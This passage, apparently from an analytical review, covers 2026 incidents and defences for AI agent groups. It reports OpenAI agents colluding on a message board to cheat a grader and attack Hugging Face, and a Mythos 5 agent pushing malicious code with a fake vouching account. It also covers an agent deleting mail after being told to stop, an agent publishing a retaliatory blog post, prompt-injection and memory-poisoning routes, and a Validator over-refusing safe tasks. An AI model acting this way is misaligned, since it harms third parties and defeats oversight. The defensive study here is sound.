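| To see what they could find | 44 |
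| Because another agent assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, assigned them, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. If the labels are roughly right, between 25 and 46 of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment or a wish to help others, depending on how much those two groups overlap. Nearly all of them also sought something for their own task.

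### "Peers doing it"

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that attacking an outside company was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Another agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it concluded that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This trust was clearly misplaced, because the second agent had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first. OpenAI cites the incident as an example of agents failing to distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

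Agents also sacrificed their own chances of success to help the group. Coordinating agents recruited others for experiments that would help them learn about the grader but would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and "we should obey collective". It later tried to delay, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it seems to have run the experiment. The sacrifice may have seemed small because many recruits believed that the grader would fail them anyway.

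No human had put any agent in charge, but one agent with a large remaining budget began handing out work. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

The agents also could not be sure who was giving the orders, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. One appears to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature showed only that two messages came from the same agent, not that the agent had any right to tell others to attack a company.

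Agents sometimes restrained each other. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another refused because it considered this social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. The second agent refused even though it had earlier found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. A few agents declined to join, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

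None of these agents told a human about the problem. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. Those agents thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and some raised the problem on the message board instead.

### What OpenAI and the investigators concluded

OpenAI identified four patterns of bad behaviour behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to each other, and it believes this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone, leading them to communicate without permission. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. One internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't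 grasp its significance. They repaired the affected service, which erased an earlier message board, and the tests resumed.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents joined the attack because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. The group achieved things that a single agent probably couldn't have, partly because some members were willing to sacrifice their own runs. But it never found a general way to fool the grader in the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

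### Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later that July. It ran two cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

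In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent seems to have mistakenly believed the project was connected to its challenge, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to vouch for it, then thanked that account for its "independent verification". It also left a message falsely telling whichever AI agent read it next that the change had already been approved. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

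Anderson describes this as agents coordinating while they pressured a maintainer, but AISI attributes the pressure to one agent with several false identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes contact between agents in a separate run, in which a Mythos 5 agent published its own GitHub login so that other agents taking the test could use it, and later added instructions for working together. Agents in later runs found and used the accounts and materials it had left. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during cyber test* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol broke into an account that another AI agent had created.

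The agents that followed those notes couldn't tell who had written them, and an outsider could have left similar ones. The sharing also means the nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. One agent's decision to leave its login in public may have led to trouble in several later runs, so nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would misbehave from a clean start.

### Did the group make its members worse?

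Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safe behaviour in individual agents often does not carry over to a group. He thinks the OpenAI agents made each other's behaviour worse. He suggests that contact may have made each agent more willing to misbehave, or that the group as a whole may have behaved worse than its members would have alone, as the consulting teams tested by Shen and colleagues did.

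His other example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group divided the work among Claude agents so that each received a task that looked harmless. This shows that a group of agents can do harm that none of them recognises. But people planned the division, so the case provides little evidence about whether agents lead each other to misbehave.

Anderson also expects groups to become more ambitious than their members, because an agent whose goal is too big to achieve alone has the most reason to recruit others. He calls the evidence from OpenAI mixed. Its agents did look for help when they got stuck, but the group's goal never went much beyond passing its test.

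He is more worried about training. Companies train agents to work as subordinates to a coordinating agent, and according to Anderson, OpenAI believes that this taught its agents to defer to others. In its own summary, OpenAI says only that training agents to work together led to the unauthorised communication. Deference is a plausible further effect. A researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that agents trained to collaborate might have taken requests on the board as instructions, but this question fell outside what they had agreed to investigate. Settling it would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained as a subordinate and one not.

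The main evidence against blaming the group is that most agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat. They were a small and unusual minority. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. The effect of contact is the difference

P(attack | agent found the board) − P(attack | same agent, no board).

The first term is about 700/1,200, or 58%. Among the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The second term is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the thousands of agents that never found the board, because most of them may not have been trying to cheat.

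Agents can also break into real systems without encouragement from other agents. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) describes three such cases and mentions no contact between agents. The Claude models thought, at least at first, that they were in a simulation, whereas many of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company. A single agent was also responsible for the pressure on AISI's maintainer.

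Contact with peers had at least two effects on the OpenAI agents. It gave them credentials and a way in, which most of them would not have found alone, and it gave them a reason to carry on. Only the second effect involves trusting peers too much, and the first could explain most of the high rate of joining. But an agent that stopped on ethical grounds and started again when a peer wrote "GO" had gained no new means of attack in between. That case, together with the agents that sacrificed their own tasks, suggests that peers changed what some agents were willing to do. The break-in looks like what Yang and colleagues call an amplified failure, in which contact spread and worsened misbehaviour that had already begun.

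Anderson acknowledges that the agents may have been easy to influence because the board justified what they were already doing. He thinks this might explain why there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. OpenAI's account, published the same day as his essay, describes a few agents that did try to stop the group.

The group may also have formed less because the agents persuaded one another than because they were alike. An earlier board had appeared in the same round of tests about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about it. Copies of one model, given the same impossible tasks, had the same idea independently, so this was partly a correlated failure.

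### What the reports leave open

LessWrong forum readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that the investigators had no access to the main model and so apparently couldn't rerun the tests with one factor changed. OpenAI had deactivated the model and cut off its own researchers' access too. A useful rerun would put the same stuck agent in a sealed copy of the test three times: with no messages, with only the technical information from the board, and with that information plus reports of what its peers were doing. Comparing the last two runs would separate the effect of encouragement from the effect of having the technical means.

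OpenAI's one comparison after the incident tested safeguards. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. During the incident they had neither, and the company's monitors of agents' reasoning weren't running. AISI had also deliberately turned off the developers' safety filters and allowed internet access. Some of its instructions wrongly led agents to think that the challenge had no permitted solution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that AI systems hack when asked to.

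Test conditions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that similar behaviour in several companies' models suggests a persistent problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. But all these agents were working on hacking challenges, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents that answer email or book meetings would do the same.

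The public also sees only part of what happened. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not examine the message boards that agents had used in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.

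One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more. Those visits increased the number of transcripts they had from about 285 to about 1,300. The first set covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack, by OpenAI's estimate, while the final set covered over 90% of what agents did on the board that week.

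Other incidents may never be discovered. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and none of the affected companies had noticed them. METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders review the worst. Measuring how often contact between agents leads to harm would also require logging the runs in which agents found each other and nothing went wrong.

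## Personal agents connected to messaging and social accounts

Personal agents mostly read email, arrange meetings and buy things through their owners' real accounts, unlike the laboratories' hacking agents. A personal agent's mistakes usually do less harm, but they affect people who never agreed to take part in a test.

### OpenClaw, Muse and Dots

An OpenClaw agent can access everything on its owner's computer unless the owner restricts it, and the owner decides when it runs and who may message it. Meta, by contrast, launched its agent, Muse, as a finished product on 8 September 2026. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* reports that it was at first available only to adults in the US, who message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. CNA reported on 21 October that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the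 US and Canada had set up accounts. According to tbreak, Muse can connect to email, calendars, payments, fitness services and smart-home devices. Social Media Today reports that it can also connect to the owner's Facebook and Instagram profiles. SiliconANGLE points out that these connections give Meta access to far more information than Facebook and Instagram do.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after its owner closes the app. It might turn a recipe the owner saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or negotiate a lower bill. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, where a separate agent called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also asks its owner before sending an email or buying something. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and its owner can let it read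 email but not send it.

OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, on 29 September for higher-paying subscribers. They reached the $20-a-month tier on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and answers its owner in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, or by text message. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices, without being asked, that a television its owner bought is now $300 cheaper, and requests a refund once the owner approves.

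Dots also deal with people other than their users. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a trial by the journalist Casey Newton, whose dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and answered questions from a bookkeeper. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's document by finding Newton's lease and checking budget files.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that owners can set and a separate check that runs before a dot acts. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from a security advice site, summarises OpenAI's help pages. A dot needs approval before it signs in with a saved password, and OpenAI designed it to ask before a payment or booking. The owner must personally carry out the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password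 or transferring money.

OpenAI and Meta both admit that prompt injection can still work. OpenAI says in its help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, that its protections reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the model family that powers its agent and was written before the agent's launch. It describes the model as susceptible to such attacks when it works as an agent. Mathrubhumi reports, without giving a source, that attacks occasionally got past Muse's safeguards in pre-launch tests.

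Meta doesn't state in its announcement which model the Sentinel uses or how often it stops a harmful message. If the Sentinel runs on the same model as Muse, it may overlook the same problems.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who had coined the term "prompt injection" three years earlier, described what he called the "lethal trifecta" for AI agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent with all three can try to make it send them private data.

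Removing any one part prevents this kind of theft. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak, and an agent that reads only its owner's words never sees the attacker's instructions. An agent that can't send anything out may still obey the attacker, but it can't leak the data.

An email account has all three parts, because the mail is private, strangers write much of it, and the agent can reply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this example when the company released an earlier agent in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*, he warned that if an owner tells an agent to handle email and do whatever is necessary, a malicious message could trick it into exposing data.

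An agent can leak private information by opening a web page, even if it never sends a message. Whoever runs the site receives the address the agent requests, so an attacker can try to get the agent to request an address that contains private information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve this, because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if that exact address is already in an independent index of the public web, built without access to users' conversations. An address made up to carry one person's data is unlikely to be in the index. The check doesn't make the page trustworthy, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it does.

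A stricter option is to disable the features that could leak data. *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting that turns off live browsing, agent mode and the deep research tool. This also removes most of what people want from an agent, so it is a poor fit for someone who bought a personal agent to handle their email.

Muse and dots keep all three parts and ask the owner to approve some of what goes out. This can work well if the owner reads each request, but OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through without thinking. Some approvals also cover more than one action. According to Xcelcor, once an owner approves a dot's login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

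The trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent can also delete an inbox or publish an insult, neither of which requires sending private data to anyone. The trifecta also shows only that theft is possible. To judge how likely it is, owners would need to know how often their agent obeys strangers.

### A joke in a group chat

Suppose Maya's agent answers her email, reads a group chat where she and her friends plan cycling trips, and keeps notes. In March, one friend jokes that Sam is in charge of everybody's calendar, and the agent writes in its notes, "Sam manages Maya's calendar." In June, Sam emails to ask which weekends Maya is free. The agent finds the note and sends him her whole calendar, which includes a job interview she had told nobody about.

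Nobody attacked Maya, but her agent had access to a private calendar, received a joke from someone with no authority over that calendar, and leaked information by email. The joke and the leak were three months apart, and someone who tested the agent with only the joke, or only Sam's email, would have found nothing wrong.

The note also left out who made the remark and that it was a joke. If the agent had written "a friend joked in the cycling chat that Sam runs everyone's diary", it would have had much less reason to treat Sam as Maya's assistant.

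Lasting memory therefore weakens the sensible precaution of splitting an agent's work across separate conversations. An owner might have the agent read strangers' messages in one conversation and handle private files in another, so that neither has all three parts of the trifecta. But if both conversations use the same notes, a stranger's words can still reach the conversation that handles private files.

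Memory also lets small risks build up. Suppose an agent has ten conversations a day that include outside text, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving a false or hostile note. The chance that at least one such note is in memory after n conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

if the conversations are independent and nobody deletes anything. That is about 26% after a month (n = 300) and 97% after a year. Without memory, a text that misleads the agent affects only the conversation in which it appears. Most bad notes would do no harm, but an owner who notices odd behaviour in June has little reason to look at a chat from March.

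Owners can remove a bad note from an agent's memory only if they know about it. OpenClaw's owners can open and edit the text files that hold its memory. Meta says Muse forgets specific things when its owner tells it to. This helps if the owner can guess what Muse has learned. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Xcelcor, users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Owners can see what their dot has done in an activity log, but they may struggle to work out why without seeing its memories.

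### Documented cases

The best-documented harm to OpenClaw owners came from add-ons called skills, which people share in a public library called ClawHub. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. It linked 335 of them to a single campaign. The skills in that campaign posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and told the user to install another program first. That program was malware, in many cases a known password stealer for Macs.

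Much of this is an old trick, also used by fake phone apps, that fools the owner as much as the agent. The 12% is a share of the skills on offer and doesn't show how many people installed a malicious one. But a malicious add-on gains more by getting into an agent than into most apps, because the agent already has access to its owner's mail and files.

Another case that month involved no attacker. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to fit the model's limits and lost her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting her mail and kept going when she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end it.

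Unlike Maya's agent, which remembered something it should have ignored, Yue's forgot a rule it needed. The rule existed only as text in the conversation, so it could disappear like any other text. The approval steps that Meta and OpenAI describe run partly outside the main agent, which should make them harder to lose. But Meta's announcement gives sending an email and making a purchase as its examples, and doesn't mention deleting anything.

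The third case harmed someone who had no agent. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution and had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then looked up his past work and published a blog post that attacked him by name, accused him of prejudice against AI, and speculated that he felt threatened. After people objected, it posted an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects.

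The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. They said they had given the agent little supervision and had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They also shared its personality file, which told it to have strong opinions and not to back down. If this account is true, an insistent personality, a rejected proposal and access to a blog were enough to produce the post, without anyone tricking the agent. But the only evidence that the agent acted alone comes from the person who ran it, who had an obvious reason to say so, and Shambaugh had no way to check.

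This agent would not have counted as dangerous under the trifecta criteria, because it used only public information against Shambaugh. An approval step for public posts would probably have helped, if the owner had read the posts. OpenClaw's default instructions now include such a step, though owners can rewrite those instructions.

The makers' announcements and press reports about Muse and Dots cited here describe no case in which one of these agents harmed its owner or anyone else. This is weak evidence of safety, because most of these sources are launch news and advice on settings from the products' first weeks, and a leak like Maya's might go unnoticed by everyone except Sam.

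### Which risks carry over

In the two-week live test, a tester impersonated an OpenClaw agent's owner by using a false display name in a new private channel, and took over the agent. For Muse and dots, this risk is an inference and probably smaller, because their owners normally write from an account that the company already recognises, so a new display name shouldn't be enough. Someone with a stolen phone or account might still get in. An impostor could also email the agent from an unfamiliar address and claim to be its owner, and the agent would have to recognise that it shouldn't take orders by email.

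There is stronger evidence for the risk that agents leak information to the wrong audience. Agents in the live test sent private mail to people who asked indirectly, and agents on Microsoft's internal platform gave personal details to a friendly go-between. Newton's dot does similar work when it answers a bookkeeper or searches his files for a broker. These results may not apply to Muse and dots, which run on other models and have approval steps that the tested agents lacked. An owner who approves each email could catch a leak, but might miss one deep in a long, routine reply.

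The leaked information may also belong to someone else. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written about OpenAI's earlier agent, raises the question of what happens to the data of a user's family and employer. Maya can accept the risk to her own calendar, but the agent's notes also contain messages from her friends, who were never asked to accept it.

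Evidence on manipulation by peer agents comes mainly from simulated markets and negotiations, not from products of this kind. Muse is meant to negotiate for its owner, for example to sell a car for more or lower a bill, according to Meta. The other party could use an agent too. In Microsoft's tests, even models that resisted dishonest sellers often settled for poor deals. An owner whose agent sells a car for $300 too little may never know, so such losses are unlikely to appear in any list of incidents, even if they are already happening.

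The evidence is weakest for spread through contacts, because the successful tests ran on closed networks. Requiring owners to approve messages should make spread harder still. Suppose each agent carrying a harmful instruction tries to send it to five others, and half of those that receive it become carriers. Each carrier then produces an average of 2.5 more, so the instruction spreads. If owners approve only one in five of these messages, each carrier produces an average of 0.5, and the instruction dies out. This is an inference from arithmetic, and it fails if owners approve everything or if agents can message each other without approval.

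Muse and dots also differ from OpenClaw in that each product's maker runs every copy. A weakness in Muse could therefore cause a correlated failure across millions of accounts. But Meta can also correct every copy at once, while each OpenClaw owner has to install the fix. Which of these matters more probably depends on whether the company or an attacker finds the weakness first.

### Who could have prevented it

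An owner controls what the agent can reach, who may write to it and how closely to supervise it. MJ Rathbun's owner chose the personality file and didn't read the posts, and could have made either choice differently without any technical skill. But this control has limits. Yue gave a clear instruction that the software lost, and Maya would have had to guess that a joke had become a rule. It seems unfair to hold the owner of a dot responsible for a bad memory that the product doesn't let them see.

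An agent's maker decides its default settings, which records its owner can inspect and which actions need approval. The makers of Muse and dots also choose the model and run the agent's computer, so they can prevent more than OpenClaw's volunteer developers can. Makers have a commercial reason to be careful, because people won't connect their email to an agent they distrust, but they also have reasons to limit interruptions. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* reports that Zuckerberg said Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions. Meta would earn less from an agent that often stops to ask whether a purchase is wise.

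Meta's announcement mentions cover only for purchases. Link, the payment service that Muse uses, offers cover for damaged or lost items and free returns on eligible purchases. The announcement mentions no compensation for a leaked mailbox or for a third party harmed by a Muse. Unlike a purchase, a disclosure such as Sam learning about Maya's interview can't be undone.

Platforms control accounts and what gets published. ClawHub could check skills before listing them, and OpenClaw began scanning them that February. A chat service can give the agent a fixed account number for each sender, so the agent doesn't have to rely on display names, which senders can change. A site that hosts code or blogs can label agents' accounts and suspend the ones that harass people. But it often can't tell who owns the agent behind an account, and an owner who wants to stay hidden can leave the label off. When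 someone uses Muse in WhatsApp, Meta both makes the agent and runs the platform, so it has less excuse for missing safeguards.

Someone who pretends to be the owner chooses to deceive the agent and is plainly to blame for what follows, even if a better agent would have refused. The friend who joked about Sam isn't to blame, because people don't expect a remark in a group chat to become an instruction and may not know that an agent is reading. It is up to Maya to tell the group about the agent, which would give them a chance to be more careful.

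Shambaugh could reject the code and answer the blog post, but he couldn't switch off the agent, see its instructions or find out who owned it.

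## Defences that have been tested

Yang and colleagues suggest five questions for judging any control that an owner, maker or platform puts on an agent: which attack it should interrupt, what information it has, when it can act, what it has to trust, and what can still be repaired if it fails. A control can work well on one agent and still leave a team of agents exposed. For example, a filter on the reader agent's inbox doesn't check the summary that agent sends on.

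| Defence | What it can prevent | Information it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | A stranger posing as the owner or a teammate | An account number or cryptographic signature | Locks out an owner who has lost the account or key |
| Provenance | A stranger's text gaining authority as agents pass it on | The origin of each piece of text, through every rewrite | Record-keeping, and alarms over harmless reuse |
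| Narrow permissions | Actions outside an agent's job | Each action before it runs | Blocks useful tasks that the rules didn't foresee |
| Limits on trust | One agent swaying a group | Who is in the group and who influences whom | Ignores a peer that is right |
| Monitoring | Further harm once something looks wrong | Messages and actions across the team | False alarms, and a large store of private messages |
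| Recovery | Lasting harm from an attack that got through | Every copy of the bad instruction and every permission it gained | Good work lost along with the bad |

### Identity and provenance

In the live test, checking the sender's account number would have stopped the person posing as the owner. Meta (2026) describes a stronger check for agents that work inside the company. Each agent has its own credentials, and when it calls another service it sends a signed token naming both itself and the person it is acting for. Because Meta runs both the agents and the services, it can then enforce rules about which agents may change a particular database. Strangers' emails to a personal agent and posts on Moltbook carry no such token.

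Knowing who sent a message also doesn't show where its content came from. If the reader agent's summary carried a provenance record, the main agent could see that the request to pay came from a stranger.

*AGATE* (2026) tested a system that checks where an action's permission and material came from. Across 153 recorded attack chains and further tests, the system had trouble when agents rewrote values before passing them to a tool, and when they had good reasons to reuse outside content. The second problem is hard to avoid because an agent paying a genuine invoice has to copy the account number from a supplier's email, just as it would when paying a fake one. Provenance can show that the number came from outside, but somebody still has to decide whether the supplier is real.

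### Blocking an action after an agent has been fooled

A permission check can stop a harmful action even when nobody has noticed the deception. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a team of four agents that could change records of 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. A Supervisor passed each task to a Researcher, which looked up documents, then to a Validator, which approved or refused the task, and finally to an Executor, which carried it out. Only the Researcher and the Validator used a language model, Gemma 4 31B. The study used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran most tests three times.

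Before acting, the Executor checked for a signed token, valid once and for one task, as evidence that the task had been approved. It also used a separate program, called a "policy oracle", to look up whether written rules allowed that action on those records.

Many studies count only whether an attack ended in a harmful action. Safin and colleagues also measured whether it defeated the agent under attack:

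judgement bypass rate = unsafe tasks that got past the Validator's review / all unsafe tasks under attack

The first attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals, so the judgement bypass rate was 100% by design. Every unsafe action went through when both of the Executor's checks were off, and none did when both were on, even though the routine was still approving everything.

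The researchers then gave the attacker the secret signing key and switched the checks on and off separately.

| Checks switched on | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

Anyone who holds the key can sign a harmful request, so the token added no protection here. It should help more against an attacker without the key, but this experiment didn't test that. The experiment was also a single run of 60 trials per row.

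The second attack left the Validator in place and planted a document falsely claiming that the task already had approval. The Validator never approved an unsafe task because of this claim, but it became overcautious and refused 49.1% of the safe tasks. (It refused 59.3% with the Executor's checks off, but those checks come after the Validator, so the difference is probably due to chance.) The attack caused no harmful action but still blocked about half of the team's legitimate work, which might be enough for a competitor.

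Safin and colleagues reduced the damage by adding an Observer, an extra call to the same model, between the Researcher and the Validator. It changed the text only by removing claims that somebody had already approved the task, and it could not approve or block anything. False alarms fell from 49.1% to 7.4% of safe tasks, and the team completed the rest.

With the suspicious claims removed, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks (about three of 72 trials), and the Executor blocked all of them. These are the only trials in which the Executor blocked an unsafe task that a working model had approved, since the first attack left no working model to mislead. The argument for separating permission from judgement doesn't depend on these few trials, because the policy oracle never reads the documents, so a misleading document can't affect its decisions.

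The defence depends on having the right rules. One version of the rules copied the test's own labels for safe and unsafe tasks, so it could hardly fail. The researchers also wrote a list of permitted actions without using the labels. The list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, but the same group had written both. The planted claims were also blatant, and the Observer might miss subtler ones. The false-alarm rate without the Observer is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 70%.

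Outside the experiment, many bad decisions fall within an agent's permissions. An agent allowed to pay suppliers can pay a fake invoice without breaking any rule. A spending limit or a list of known suppliers would reduce the risk, but the list would delay the first payment to every new supplier.

Rules are also harder to write for some tools than for others. *INFUSE* (2026) added two kinds of permission control to agents that used a command line, where a single command can do almost anything. Neither control made the agents measurably safer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time without a control and 27.1% with one of them. GPT-4o-mini's score for useful work fell from 54.0% to 31.5% under one control and to 17.0% under the other. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations of the controls and doesn't extend it to permission checks in general. Still, the results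 give owners who narrow an agent's permissions a reason to measure whether attacks succeed less often and how much work the agent can still do.

### Fourteen routes into a team of six

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared four defences on a team of AI agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator coordinated five agents, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers made 50 attempts on each of 14 attack routes. Three routes went through the user's input, four through tools and documents, four through messages between agents, and three through the way the orchestrator assigned and combined work.

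The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The last column averages the results, giving each of the 14 routes equal weight.

| Defence | User input | Tools | Between agents | Orchestrator | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Content checks at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
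| Narrow permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report 4.2% for all four defences together, although their figures average 3.2%. Either is a large fall from the 31.2% average without defences. Used alone, the content checks lowered the average by 13.1 percentage points, signing by 10.2, monitoring by 9.5 and permissions by 5.1. These reductions add up to 37.9 points, more than the original 31.2, so the defences stop some of the same attacks and the improvement can't be divided neatly among them.

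Some of the individual results are hard to explain. The content checks covered messages between agents, yet attacks through those messages succeeded exactly as often as before. According to Paul and Nandy, signing blocks three of the four attack routes between agents. The fourth, which floods an agent with text until it loses track of its instructions, worked 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on that route, the average across all four could not be below 7%, but the table lists it as 2.8%. It is also unclear why signing would stop an agent that has been fooled, since its software would sign the bad message like any other. The overall fall in successful attacks is more credible than the figures for how much each defence contributed.

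The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds. The content checks also blocked 2.3% of legitimate material. If that rate applies to each message separately, a job with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of losing at least one.

These results may not fully carry over to other systems. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all well behind current models, and the 31.2% figure uses the worst-performing model on each route. Paul and Nandy refined their attacks until they got past the written instructions but didn't refine them again to get past the new defences, so the test favours the defences. They cite a review in which attackers who adapted succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The agents also had fixed roles, so a monitor could learn who normally writes to whom. A personal agent that hears from new people every day has no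 such pattern. The finding most likely to hold elsewhere is that each defence covered some routes and left others open, while the 4.2% figure applies only to this system.

### Watching the team and limiting trust

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked where attacks stopped, which an overall success rate doesn't show. Wang put a unique random string into hostile text and followed it through 950 runs with five models to see whether the text reached an agent, entered its memory, passed to another agent or led to an action. The string reached every model in every run, and the models differed only in what happened afterwards. A monitor placed only where the text entered would have missed those differences.

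Monitors placed further inside the system also have weaknesses. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor attached to one agent may have detailed records but miss an attack that crosses several agents, while one that covers the whole team may have to work from coarser logs. A team-wide monitor also gathers everyone's messages in one place, which makes it a good target for an attacker.

Limits on trust depend on knowing who belongs to the group. The opinion model described earlier suggests making agents harder to sway, adding honest agents or trusting outliers less. Older work on unreliable computers shows that, in the classical setting, a group of n members can reach a sound decision despite f malicious ones only if f < n/3, so seven agents can cope with two attackers but not three. On an open site, an attacker can add accounts until this limit is passed. If 100 honest agents take part,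 50 fake ones are enough to break the guarantee, and the average owner in Moltbook's exposed database had 88 accounts.

### After an attack gets through

Removing the source of an attack doesn't undo it, or as Yang and colleagues write, "containment is not recovery." Suppose the stranger's email has led the reader agent to save a harmful instruction, and the main agent has copied it into its notes and set up a scheduled task. Deleting the email leaves all of that in place. To recover, the owner has to find everything that came from the email, cancel any permissions granted because of it, repair the agents' memory and check that the repair worked.

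If the owner misses a single copy of an instruction, the trouble can start again. With ten copies and a 90% chance of finding each, the owner has only about a 35% chance of finding them all. Provenance records would help a great deal, because the owner could search for everything derived from one email. Restoring an old backup is simpler, but it erases anything useful the agents have learned since and can't recall messages they have already sent.

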